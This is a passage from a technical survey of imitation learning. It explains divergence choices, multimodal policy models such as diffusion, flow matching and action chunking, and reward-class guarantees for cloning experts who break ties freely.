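| AIRL (adversarial) | States and actions together | Reverse |
| GAIL (adversarial) | States and actions together | Jensen–Shannon, a symmetric compromise |

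Ke and colleagues instead connect DAgger with total variation distance. They also found that, in their small problems, the policy that minimized the Jensen–Shannon divergence mixed the modes, as with the forward KL divergence.

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that researchers often recommend reverse divergence for imitation because averaging between modes can be dangerous. The evidence that it helps with ties comes mostly from toy problems. Ke and colleagues tested it on the three-action choice and a three-by-three grid with a bad square in the middle. They also ran larger simulated control tasks, but those demonstrations had only one mode, and the researchers had to mix some of the true reward into training to get reliable results.

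Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to test whether the direction of the divergence explains why adversarial methods often beat cloning when demonstrations are scarce. FAIRL keeps the adversarial training but uses the forward divergence. They concluded that most of the adversarial methods' advantage came from matching the states the expert visits.

Reverse divergence is also harder to use because it requires the expert's probability for whatever the learner does, which a log of the expert's choices does not supply. The learner therefore has to act during training, and another model has to estimate how closely its actions resemble the expert's. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers minimises forward divergence, while minimising reverse divergence requires additional prompts and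 answers that the learner generates itself.

If the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, both divergences are zero at that policy, and the choice between them matters much less. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that flexible models such as diffusion and flow policies may reduce the difference between the two objectives, though they can still perform differently in practice.

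### Copying the wrong part

Christiano objects in *Against mimicry* that a learner that cannot match a person exactly may copy the wrong part of their behavior. In his example, someone trains a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as she does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates her best by knocking the blocks over every time.

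Minimizing the reverse divergence, which kept the car away from the crate, gives exactly this answer. The person never stacks slowly, so any chance of slow stacking makes the divergence infinite, while constant failure gives log 20, or about 3. The forward divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because it can never stack in 3 seconds. Even if the model assigns fast stacking a tiny fixed probability to avoid this, log loss is lowest when the robot puts all its remaining probability on collapse, the only other outcome in the recordings.

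Ties can cause a similar failure without any physical limitation. Suppose that at one crate in 1,000 there is a cyclist on the left, and the driver then always goes right. A model too small to learn everything might copy her 70–30 split and ignore cyclists, for an average log loss of 0.611. Another might always avoid the cyclist but choose left or right with equal probability at all other crates, for a loss of 0.692. Log loss favours the first model, which drives at the cyclist seven times in ten. This is because the driver's habit affects nearly every recording and the cyclist affects almost none, and log loss does not account for which of them matters.

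*Against mimicry* itself suggests a partial remedy, which is to have the person operate the robot by remote control when recording demonstrations. She would then have to stack slowly too, and the robot could copy her. This deals with differences between bodies, but a model can also fail to match the expert because it is too small or has too little data. Another remedy is to measure mismatch in a way that treats slow stacking as closer to fast stacking than to a collapse. Somebody then has to decide which differences matter, which gives up much of the advantage of not needing a reward.

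Christiano develops a third remedy in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, where the person performs the task in a way the learner can imitate. An evaluator tries to tell the two apart. The person must always complete the task, but otherwise the person and the machine each try to look like the other. If both can do the task the same way, such as by stacking slowly, they can settle on that. This takes a lot of human labour and cannot repair existing recordings.

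Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximise either a reward inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce what the person intended. He considers this sensible but thinks direct imitation is still worth trying to fix, because maximisation may bring its own problems.

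## Models that can represent several actions for one state

A learner can avoid both averaging the expert's actions and dropping some of them if its model can match the expert's distribution over actions in each state. This is easy when there are only a few possible actions, such as left and right. It is harder when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle or the positions of a robot's joints, because the model then has to give high probability to separate parts of a range and little or none to the values between them.

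Several families of models can represent more than one action for a state. They differ in their training loss and in how they draw an action. In the examples below, +1 again means steering left around the crate, −1 means steering right around it, and 0 means driving into it.

### Bins and bell curves

An engineer can divide the range of steering angles from −1.05 to +1.05 into 21 bins of width 0.1. The policy is then a classifier with the loss $-\log p_b(s)$, where $p_b(s)$ is the probability it gives to the bin $b$ that contains the recorded angle. It draws a bin from these probabilities and steers at the bin's centre, which introduces a rounding error of up to 0.05. At the crate, it learns to give probability 0.7 to the bin around +1, 0.3 to the bin around −1 and almost nothing to the bins in between.

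With 21 bins per joint, a robot arm with seven joints would need $21^7$ bins, or about 1.8 billion, to cover every combination. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* that the usual solution is to give each dimension of the action its own bins. Machado and Antonelo (2026) warn in *Diffusion-2BC* that this can separate dimensions that belong together. Suppose the driver passes half the time on the left, slowly because there is a ditch, and half the time on the right, fast. A policy that draws side and speed independently will pass the ditch fast in a quarter of its approaches. Drawing the side first and then the speed given the side avoids this, but takes one prediction per dimension.

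A mixture density network keeps the angle continuous. It outputs several bell curves for each state, with a weight for each, and its loss is

$$-\log \sum_k w_k(s)\,\mathcal N\big(a;\,\mu_k(s),\sigma_k^2(s)\big),$$

where $w_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the weight, centre and width of curve $k$. To act, the policy picks a curve according to the weights and draws an angle from it. With an even split between +1 and −1, the best single bell curve, whose peak is at the crate, has a loss of 1.42. Two curves of width 0.1 at +1 and −1 have a loss of −0.69 (log loss can be negative for continuous actions) and give the crate practically no probability.

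The engineer has to choose the number of curves in a mixture density network in advance, and training does not always place them well. In a 2022 test, *Behavior Transformers* replaced its output layer with a mixture density network. The new version reached 30% of the original's success in a driving simulator and about 85% in two robot tasks.

### Clusters with a correction

*Behavior Transformers* combines bins with continuous output. Before training, it sorts all recorded actions into clusters using k-means, an algorithm that places $k$ centres so that each action lies close to one of them. With two clusters, the centres at the crate are near +1 and −1, and a recorded angle of 0.9 becomes "cluster +1, correction −0.1". A transformer network reads the last few observations, then outputs a probability $p_j$ and a correction $\delta_j$ for every cluster $j$. If the recorded action $a$ belongs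 to the cluster with centre $A_j$, the loss is

$$-(1-p_j)^g \log p_j + \big\|(a-A_j)-\delta_j(s)\big\|^2.$$

To act, the policy samples a cluster and adds the correction for that cluster to its centre. The squared error is harmless here because it averages actions only within a cluster, so it never averages left passes with right passes.

The factor $(1-p_j)^g$ turns ordinary log loss into "focal loss", which gives more weight to actions to which the model assigns low probability. This changes the frequencies the model learns, although an even split stays even. For the 70–30 driver, the best prediction is 70–30 with $g = 0$ but about 58–42 with $g = 2$, however much data there is.

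In the driving simulator, where half the demonstrations went left around a block and half went right, the policy from *Behavior Transformers* went left in 34% of runs and right in 64%. A network trained with squared error went right in 98% of runs and never went left. In this case, representing both routes made the policy more like the drivers but did not help it reach the goal more often.

K-means works less well on long sequences of actions. *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a learned code in a model called VQ-BeT. An encoder compresses a short sequence of actions into a vector, and the model finds the nearest vector in a list called a codebook. It then finds the entry in a second codebook that is nearest to the remaining difference. A decoder turns the sum of the two entries back into actions. The loss for this stage is the absolute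 error of the reconstruction plus terms that pull the encoder's output and the codebook entries together.

A transformer then learns to predict the two codes, using focal loss, and a correction, using absolute error. At the crate, the first code might stand for "swerve left" and the second for how sharply. In its original comparison with methods including *Behavior Transformers* and diffusion policies, VQ-BeT did best in five of seven simulated tasks. It also ran about five times as fast as the diffusion policies in simulation because it needs only one pass through the network.

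### Energy models

An energy model scores actions instead of producing them. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) trains a network $E(s,a)$ to give recorded actions a low score, called energy, and other actions a high one. The corresponding probability of an action is proportional to $e^{-E(s,a)}$. Computing it exactly would require adding up this quantity over every possible action, so training compares the recorded action $a$ with a sample of alternatives $\tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_m$:

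$$-\log \frac{e^{-E(s,a)}}{e^{-E(s,a)}+\sum_j e^{-E(s,\tilde a_j)}}.$$

To act, the policy searches for the action with the lowest energy. It can try many candidates and refine the best, or follow the slope of the energy downhill while adding random noise.

At the crate, the trained network's energy has minima at +1 and −1 and is higher between them. When a recording shows a left pass, the alternatives may include "right", and training then raises the energy of "right". Recordings of right passes lower it. If the alternatives are drawn evenly from the whole range, the two effects balance when the minima differ by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The energies therefore reflect how often the driver passes on each side, but a policy that picks the lowest-energy action will always go left. With an even split, small training errors decide which side it takes. The noisy downhill search can reach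 both minima.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) reports that implicit behavioral cloning was hard to train. Its error jumped suddenly, and its success rate rose and fell between checkpoints. The paper attributes this to the sampled alternatives, which only roughly represent all the actions the expert did not take.

### Latent variables

A network can also represent two choices through an extra input $z$, called a latent variable, whose value determines which choice it makes. If positive values of $z$ mean left and negative values mean right, drawing $z$ from a distribution symmetric around zero makes the two equally likely. The recordings contain no value for $z$, so an encoder must infer one during training.

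The best-known robot policy of this kind is ACT, or Action Chunking Transformers, from *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023). During training, its encoder reads the recorded actions and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a bell curve $q$ over $z$. A decoder receives a draw from this curve, along with the camera images and joint positions, and predicts the actions. The loss is

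$$\operatorname{mean}|a-\hat a| \;+\; \beta\, D\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $\hat a$ is the prediction and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard bell curve, known as the prior. The second term keeps $z$ close to values that the policy could draw by itself when no recording is available.

This term also penalizes the information in $z$. Datres and colleagues prove that a latent variable that identifies one of $K$ equally common modes has a divergence of at least $\log K$, which is 0.69 for left and right. The average absolute error at the crate is 1 without $z$ and 0 with a perfect $z$, so using $z$ lowers the loss only if $0.69\beta < 1$, or $\beta$ is below about 1.4. ACT's original training command sets $\beta$ to 10. At a smaller $\beta$, $z$ can encode the choice between left and right, but the values drawn from the prior then have to cover the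 regions the decoder learned to use.

When it runs, ACT fixes $z$ at zero, the mean of the prior, instead of sampling it, and so gives one answer per observation, as does the newer *ACiT* (2026). Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, points out that under absolute error the best single prediction is the median of each action in the sequence taken separately, and that those medians may form a sequence nobody demonstrated. Suppose three drivers swerve left, each at a different moment, with steering sequences (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). At each moment, two of the three are driving straight, so the median sequence is (0, 0, 0), which steers straight into the crate.

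The original ACT paper reported that removing the encoder cut success on two simulated tasks with human demonstrations from 35.3% to 2%. Kang repeated the experiment and did not find this drop. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.0 to +13.6. On ACT's tasks, the latent variable $z$ did little to help the decoder reconstruct the recorded actions at any positive $\beta$ tested. Kang also built demonstrations with a choice that was not initially visible in the observation. A small enough $\beta$ made $z$ useful for reconstructing them, but success did not improve in a test with low $\beta$. This is unsurprising because the policy sets $z$ to zero when it acts.

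### Diffusion

Diffusion policies start with random noise and refine it into an action. To make a training example, the engineer takes a recorded action $a$, chooses a noise level $k$ at random and mixes in noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard bell curve:

$$a^k = c_k\,a + \sqrt{1-c_k^2}\;\varepsilon.$$

The number $c_k$ is close to 1 at low noise levels and close to 0 at high ones. The network sees the noisy action, the noise level and the state, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is

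$$\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(s,a^k,k)-\varepsilon\big\|^2.$$

To choose an action, the policy starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network predicts. Many versions also add a little fresh noise at each step. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used 10 steps on a real robot, taking about a tenth of a second in total.

The loss is again a squared error, so the network still averages, but over the recordings that could have produced a particular noisy action. As the noise decreases, these soon come mostly from one side. Suppose the driver's passes split evenly between left and right, and the noisy action is 0.5. At a high noise level, with $c_k = 0.1$, the chance that it came from a left pass is only 53%. At a lower noise level, with $c_k = 0.8$, the chance is 90%. The early steps therefore move the action towards the middle, and the later steps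 move it towards whichever side is closer.

In a 2023 demonstration, Chi and colleagues placed a simulated robot where it could go round a T-shaped block on either side before pushing it. Their diffusion policy took both sides about equally often and kept to one side within each run. A mixture model and Implicit Behavioral Cloning favoured one side, and Behavior Transformers switched between the two sides. The demonstration does not show whether the ability to represent both routes explains the higher success rates of diffusion policies on robot tasks.

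A model that can represent both turns at an intersection can still drive poorly. Machado and Antonelo found that a basic diffusion policy could turn both left and right but drove inconsistently through a simulated town without route instructions. They added a second output, trained with squared error, to help the network learn useful features of the image. The squared error did no harm because the policy never used this output to act, and they removed it after training. In a separate test with several valid answers, adding the second output cut the average distance to the valid region by about 10% compared with diffusion alone.

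### Flow matching, with an example by hand

Flow matching replaces the noisy refinement with a smooth path from noise to action. Training draws a noise value $x_0$ from a standard bell curve, a recorded action $a$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and marks the point

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,a$$

on the straight line between them. The network learns the velocity along that line, with the loss

$$\big\|v_\theta(s,x_t,t)-(a-x_0)\big\|^2.$$

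To act, the policy draws $x_0$ and follows $dx/dt = v_\theta(s,x,t)$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$. In *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe both diffusion and flow policies as a function $a=G(s,z)$ that turns a state and a random input into an action.

At the crate, with an even split, we can work out the ideal velocity exactly. Someone who knows both the current point $x$ and the action $a$ can recover the noise as $x_0=(x-ta)/(1-t)$, so the velocity is $a-x_0=(a-x)/(1-t)$. The network does not know $a$ and predicts the average:

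$$v(x,t)=\frac{m(x,t)-x}{1-t},\qquad m(x,t)=\tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the average of the actions that could have led to point $x$ at time $t$. Its formula comes from comparing two bell curves of width $1-t$, one centred at $t$ for left passes and the other at $-t$ for right passes.

Suppose the policy draws the noise value 0.4 and takes four steps of length 0.25:

| Time $t$ | Position $x$ | Average action $m$ | Velocity $v$ | Next position |
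|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 1.00 |

The position first drifts towards the middle, because the noise carries no information yet about the side. It then turns and ends at +1, a left pass. A start at −0.4 follows the mirror-image path to −1. For a driver who passes on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, the exact flow sends noise values below −0.52 to the right and all others to the left, since a standard bell curve has 30% of its probability below −0.52.

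Fewer draws end near the crate when the model takes more steps. A single step of length 1 lands at zero, where the crate is, from any start (from 0.4, for example, $0.4-0.4=0$). With four steps, noise values between about −0.05 and +0.05, which make up about 4% of draws, still end closer to the crate than to either clean pass. With ten steps, the share falls to about 1 in 10,000.

These figures assume the exact velocity, which a network only approximates. Datres and colleagues show that smoothness also limits how sharply a model can separate modes. A continuous function from noise to action that reaches both −1 and +1 must also pass through every value in between. If its slope is at most 10, an interval of noise at least 0.1 wide maps to actions between −0.5 and +0.5, which again accounts for about 4% of draws when the split is even. Covering many modes requires many steep transitions, and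 training methods that keep the function smooth make some modes disappear. Some policies based on variational flow matching add a latent variable to represent the choice between modes.

Fixing the noise at zero, as ACT does with its latent variable, removes the randomness but can produce worse actions. In the even split, a sample that starts at exactly zero stays there and hits the crate. Wang and colleagues note that zero is only the most likely noise value and may not lead to a good action. They train a second network by reinforcement learning to choose the noise for each state, which raised the reward in six simulated robot tasks. But their method requires a reward, which a learner with only recordings does not have.

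### Keeping to one choice

Suppose the car has ten moves before it reaches the crate. Each move takes it one position to the left or right, and it must get three positions off centre to pass. The camera cannot detect smaller offsets, so the picture looks the same until the car is clear. A driver who picks a side and keeps to it is clear after three moves. A policy that picks a side at random for every move, with equal probability, hits the crate in about 32% of approaches.

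Memory can help, because a policy that sees its recent positions or actions may be able to tell which side it has started towards. The more common remedy in robotics is to predict a block of actions, often called an action chunk. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the training objective as choosing the policy that maximises

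$$\sum \log \pi(a_t,a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+k-1}\mid o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$. At the crate, a block of three moves is "left, left, left" or "right, right, right" in every recording that starts from the centre, so one draw settles the side.

The model has to sample the block of actions as a whole. If it predicts a separate left-or-right probability for each of three actions, it can still produce "left, right, left". *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) describes how a mixture model can avoid this by using one component for the entire sequence. Diffusion and flow policies treat all the numbers in the block as one long action and refine them together.

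Predicting actions in blocks also helps when demonstrators pause. During a pause, the same image is paired with both staying still and moving on, and Chi and colleagues found that policies predicting one action at a time often got stuck. But a robot doesn't react to what it sees while carrying out a block, so their policy carries out only part of each block before predicting a new one. In their tests, carrying out eight actions at a time worked best for most tasks.

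Carrying out actions in blocks gives a policy fewer chances to switch between choices, but it can still switch at the start of each block. For example, a policy that carries out two moves at a time can go two positions left, then two positions right.

Lazzati and colleagues question whether consistency is the main benefit of blocks in practice. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, they compared blocks with a delayed policy, which chooses one action at a time from an observation several steps old. The delayed policy did as well or better, although it makes a new prediction at every step. They argue that acting on older observations matches human delays and limits the build-up of errors, and that a block policy also becomes more robust by learning to predict over several delays. However, their policies rarely produced distinct alternatives for the same observation, so the experiments provide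 little evidence about what happens when several actions are equally good.

Lei and colleagues address switching directly by separating the choice of side from the details of the movement. They call the random switching "mode bouncing", and their remedy has two stages:

1. An encoder like VQ-BeT's sorts recorded action blocks into 64 coarse modes, such as "swerve left". A classifier learns to predict the mode from the observation with log loss, and at run time the policy takes the most probable mode instead of drawing one.
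2. A second network adds the details. It learns the average velocity from noise to the required correction, a technique called MeanFlow, so that it needs only one step.

A single step failed in the flow-matching example because it produced the average of left and right. Here the mode is already fixed, so averaging within the left mode still gives a left pass. In the second stage, ordinary flow matching succeeded 69% of the time with either one or ten steps, close to MeanFlow's 72%.

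Across 18 simulated tasks, Lei and colleagues report 72% success, compared with 51% for the best diffusion and flow policies they tested. Removing the choice of mode reduced success to 56%, and removing the correction reduced it to 1%. Success also depended on the number of modes. It was 61% with 8 modes and 58% with 1,024. On a real robot, success remained relatively high even with short blocks, which give a policy more chances to switch.

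These results do not show how much of the gain came from handling ties, since the simulated demonstrations came from scripts and trained programs and may have contained few ties. Lei and colleagues also give a proof that their design has a lower minimum squared error, but it assumes that the mode of the recorded action is known. Low squared error is also a poor guide when demonstrators pass a crate equally often on the left and right, because driving straight on minimises the error.

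If the policy always takes the most probable mode, it doesn't reproduce the driver's frequencies. When the driver goes left 70% of the time, the policy always goes left. The policy can also still switch sides when the driver chooses left and right equally often, because the classifier might estimate 51% for left in one picture and 49% in the next.

### When step-by-step mixing is harmless

By a classic result, an agent can mix optimal actions from one state to the next without any loss, even though switching sides led to a crash in the example with ten moves. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In a task with many steps, the optimal set of a state contains the actions with the highest $Q^*$. If each step counts for a fraction γ < 1 of the one before, every policy that always takes an action from the optimal set is optimal,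 even if it makes a new random choice at every step.

Such a policy always takes an optimal action, so any shortfall from the best possible total reward must come from later steps. The shortfall in a state therefore equals γ times the average shortfall in the next state. If $D$ is the largest shortfall in any state, then $D \le \gamma D$. Since $\gamma < 1$, $D$ must be zero, and the policy is optimal. The same is true without discounting for a task with a fixed number of steps, provided that the state includes the number of steps left, because the shortfall is zero at the end and therefore at each earlier step.

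Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, use this property in a proof. They take two policies that are optimal for the same reward and switch from the first to the second one state at a time, and every intermediate policy is also optimal.

This is consistent with the crash, which happened because the camera showed the same picture in situations with different sets of optimal actions. With ten moves left and the car in the centre, both directions are optimal, and the car still has time to drift back. With three moves left and the car one position to the left, only left is optimal. A policy given its exact position and the number of moves left would stop weaving in time.

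The result also fails when there is no deadline or penalty for delay. Suppose a road joins villages A and B, each village also has a direct road to town, and the only reward is 1 for reaching town, however long it takes. One driver goes from A to town through B, and another goes from B to town through A. Both arrive, so both are optimal. But a learner that copies the first driver in A and the second in B will go back and forth forever and earn nothing. If it instead chooses between the two roads at random in each village, it is certain to arrive, after two trips on average.

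Even slight discounting removes this problem. If γ is 0.99, reaching town directly is worth 1 and the detour is worth 0.99, so the detour is no longer optimal. But real demonstrations probably include many small detours like this, because people often don't mind losing a second. A learner that treats all the demonstrated actions as equally good can still dither.

### Experts with different aims

Mixing can also go wrong when the demonstrations come from experts who want different things. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, each with two rewards, which we can read as speed and safety:

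| Action | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1 |
| Brisk but careful | 0.83 | 0.83 |

One expert cares only about speed and always drives fast, while the other cares only about safety and always drives cautiously. Neither policy is dominated, meaning no alternative improves speed or safety without worsening the other. Cloning the pooled recordings gives a policy that drives fast half the time and cautiously the other half, averaging 0.5 on both measures. The third action scores higher on both. More data does not help, because the clone has already learned the pooled frequencies correctly.

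The two experts are not indifferent between the same actions. No weighting of speed and safety makes "fast" and "cautious" both optimal, because they tie only when speed and safety matter equally, and "brisk but careful" then scores higher than either. If "brisk but careful" scored only 0.4 on each count, equal weights would make "fast" and "cautious" both optimal, and mixing them would do no harm.

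Training a separate clone for each expert avoids the problem but wastes data, because drivers with different aims still do the same thing in most situations. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose a compromise called multi-output augmented behavioural cloning. It requires a record of which expert supplied each demonstration and proceeds as follows:

1. Find every state in which two experts took different actions.
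2. Remove those states from the pooled data. What remains is the common data.
3. For each expert, train a clone on the common data together with all of that expert's own recordings.

If two drivers disagree only at crossroads, each clone learns the crossroads from one driver and the open road from both. For deterministic experts, the expected loss of expert $\ell$'s clone on each reward is at most

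$$\frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left(C_\ell\,\frac{|X_{\text{common}}|}{N}+\frac{|X_{\text{differ}}|}{N_\ell}\right),$$

where $|X_{\text{common}}|$ and $|X_{\text{differ}}|$ count the states where the experts agree and disagree, $N_\ell$ is the number of recordings from that expert and $N$ is the total.

Suppose there are 1,000 states and the experts disagree in 50. Each expert alone needs enough recordings to cover only those 50 states, and the experts' pooled recordings cover the other 950. The factor $C_\ell$ measures how rarely the states that matter to a given expert appear in the pooled data. If the other experts never drive on the roads that expert uses, their recordings don't help. A matching lower bound shows that no method using only recordings can avoid this dependence on the number of states and on $C_\ell$.

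In three small simulated worlds, each with two experts at opposite extremes, pooled cloning failed to reach an undominated policy even as the data grew. Separate cloning and the new method both reached one, and the new method needed less data.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also used a simulated drone, whose exact state almost never repeats, so they pooled recordings from nearby states if the actions were also similar. A wider definition of "nearby" helped when data was scarce but introduced errors when data was plentiful. This version of the method has no theoretical guarantee.

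The method cannot distinguish a difference in aims from a difference in habit. If one driver always passes the crate on the left and another always passes it on the right, the method separates their recordings of that stretch of road, even if neither driver cares which side they take. Both clones still get past the crate, but each is trained on only one driver's data for that stretch.

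## The view that any acceptable action will do

Mixture models, diffusion policies and flow policies can reproduce the whole spread of an expert's actions, but a car that has to get past a crate only needs to choose one side that works. Joshi and colleagues build a theory of imitation on this point. A contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad gets full marks for one correct proof, whether or not her method and punctuation are typical of past winners. Joshi and colleagues argue that a learner with the same aim should model which answers are correct rather than the expert's habits.

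Joshi and colleagues apply this view mainly to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model to clone expert-written answers. They point out that users and benchmarks then assess whether the model's answers are good, not how closely they match the experts' style. Even when people disagree on a question, Joshi and colleagues would rather have the model describe the uncertainty than choose an answer at random, with probabilities that match how common each answer is in some population.

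### Assumptions about answers instead of experts

Guarantees for cloning assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known and fairly small class Π. Joshi and colleagues instead assume a known, finite class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions $r(s,a)$ with values between 0 and 1. One of these functions is the true reward, but the learner does not know which. The expert may break ties in any way.

In practice, the class might be the set of functions computed by a network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a score. Each setting of the network's parameters gives one function, so $N$ parameters of 32 bits each give at most $2^{32N}$ functions. The guarantees depend on the logarithm of this number, which grows only in proportion to $N$.

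When the expert is optimal, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Any policy class can be converted into a reward class by giving, for each policy, a reward of 1 to every action it sometimes takes and 0 to all others. The resulting reward class is no larger than the policy class, and a learner that does well on it also does well on the true reward. A small reward class need not yield a small policy class, because a single reward function is compatible with a vast number of ways of breaking ties.

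If every action is correct, a learner performs perfectly without any data, but Joshi and colleagues prove that it may be unable to match a particular expert's action probabilities. Suppose the driver can safely pass every crate on either side, but has a favourite side at each, fixed by a separate coin toss before recording began. An engineer collects $n$ recordings on a road network with $2n$ equally common crates, so the recordings cover at most half of them. At each of the others, the learner has no information about the driver's favourite side, so the total variation distance between its action probabilities and hers is 1/2 on average. The average distance over all the crates is therefore at least 1/4. More recordings do not solve the problem in general, because for any $n$ there is a road network with $2n$ crates.

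In this proof, the driver's habits at one crate cannot be used to predict her habits at another. A driver who favoured the left at every crate would be easy to match. But a learner that only has to get past the crates does not need to know which kind of driver it is learning from.

### Where maximum likelihood fails

To use maximum likelihood with a reward class, an engineer has to turn the reward functions into policies. Joshi and colleagues prove that two natural ways of doing this can fail, even with only two reward functions and an expert who is always correct.

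The engineer could allow every policy that is optimal under at least one function in the class. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a set of roads, that only the right-hand side of each crate is safe or that both sides are. In fact only the right is safe, and the log shows the driver passing 1,000 different crates on the right. A policy that goes right at those 1,000 crates and left at all others would be optimal if both sides were safe, so it is allowed. It gives the recordings a probability of 1, so no policy can have a higher likelihood. But if the roads hold 100,000 equally common crates, this policy is correct at only 1% of them.

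The policy "always go right" has the same likelihood, and a real training procedure might well find it instead. The proof shows only that the likelihood does not favor this policy.

Alternatively, the engineer could allow only one policy per reward function, the one that chooses with equal probability among the answers the function counts as correct. This keeps the policy class small, but the expert may not choose that way. Suppose a question has 11 correct answers, and a rival hypothesis counts 10 answers as correct, only one of which is among the true 11. Suppose also that the expert always gives that shared answer.

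The policy for the true hypothesis gives each recording a probability of 1/11, and the policy for the rival gives it 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival, and more data increases the rival's advantage. After 100 recordings, its likelihood is about 13,800 times as high. The clone then chooses uniformly at random among the rival's 10 answers, nine of which are wrong, so it is right 10% of the time. If there were 101 correct answers and the rival allowed 100, the clone would be right 1% of the time.

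This happens because the expert's habit counts in the likelihood as evidence about which answers are correct. If she chose uniformly at random among the 11 correct answers, her first answer would rule out the rival with probability 10/11. But she has a favourite, and that answer is more probable under the hypothesis with fewer correct answers.

Joshi and colleagues prove a partial guarantee for this second approach. With enough data, the clone gives some correct answer a probability of at least $1/\kappa$ on nearly every question, where $\kappa$ is the largest number of correct answers that any hypothesis allows for a question. For essays, $\kappa$ is so large that the guarantee is useless.

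Both constructions are deliberately extreme. Neither includes anything like the extensive knowledge of plausible answers that a language model has before fine-tuning. The proofs show that a small reward class is not enough to make maximum likelihood safe, but they do not measure how often fine-tuned models give wrong answers for this reason.

### Learning by a weighted vote

Joshi and colleagues' own method considers all the hypotheses at once. It is easiest to follow when every action is either acceptable or not, and the expert's actions are always acceptable. The learner sees one state at a time, chooses an action, and then sees what the expert did there. It gets no feedback on whether its own action was acceptable.

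A simple approach is to discard every hypothesis that the expert's actions contradict and take the action that the largest number of remaining hypotheses allow. If they all allow some action, the learner takes it and cannot be wrong. If not, the expert's action must contradict at least one hypothesis, which the learner can then discard. The learner therefore makes at most $|\mathcal R|-1$ mistakes, but it can come close to making that many, which is too many for a large class.

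The improved method uses weights:

1. Give every hypothesis a weight of 1.
2. In each state, add up the weights of the hypotheses that allow each action, and take the action with the highest total.
3. After seeing the expert's action, set the weight of every hypothesis that forbids it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every hypothesis that allows the expert's action but forbids the learner's.

Suppose there are three crates and four hypotheses about which side a driver may pass them on. Under K, only the right is acceptable at each crate. Under L1, both sides are acceptable except at crate 1, where only the left is. The same exception applies to crate 2 under L2 and to crate 3 under L3. K is true, so the driver always passes on the right. If the vote is tied, the learner goes left.

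| Crate | Weights of K, L1, L2, L3 | Vote for left | Vote for right | Learner's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | Left (wrong) |
| 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | Right |

The driver passes crate 1 on the right, which eliminates L1. L2 and L3 allow both sides there, so their weights stay the same. K allows the driver's action and forbids the learner's, so its weight doubles, which decides the next two votes. Without the doubling, every vote would be tied and the learner would make a mistake at all three crates. With 1,000 hypotheses of this kind and 999 crates, the learner could make 999 mistakes using the simple vote, but would still make only one using the weighted vote.

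The proof that mistakes are always rare has two parts. The first is that the total weight never grows. Let $A$ be the weight of the hypotheses that allow the expert's action but not the learner's, and $B$ the weight of those that allow the learner's but not the expert's. Step 4 adds $A$ to the total, and step 3 removes at least $B$. The learner took the action with the highest vote, so $B \ge A$, and the total never exceeds its starting value of $|\mathcal R|$.

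The true hypothesis never loses its weight, because it allows everything the expert does. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true hypothesis forbids the learner's action, so its weight doubles. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the total. Hence

$$2^M \le |\mathcal R|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal R|.$$

The learner makes at most 9 mistakes with 1,000 hypotheses and at most 19 with a million, no matter how many states it encounters. It does not need feedback on whether an action was a mistake, because step 4 raises the weight of every hypothesis under which that action would have been one.

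### The guarantee and its limits

To turn this procedure into a policy for new states, the engineer runs it once through the $n$ recordings and saves the policy in use at each step. For each new state, the learner picks one of the $n$ saved policies at random and follows it. If the expert is optimal, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\text{expert}) - V(\text{learner}) \le \frac{16\log|\mathcal R| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{n}.$$

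With 1,000 reward functions and δ = 0.05, about 3,100 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.05. Cloning needed about 133,000 for the same guarantee when the expert could break ties freely at 1,000 crates. The number of equally good actions does not appear in the first bound.

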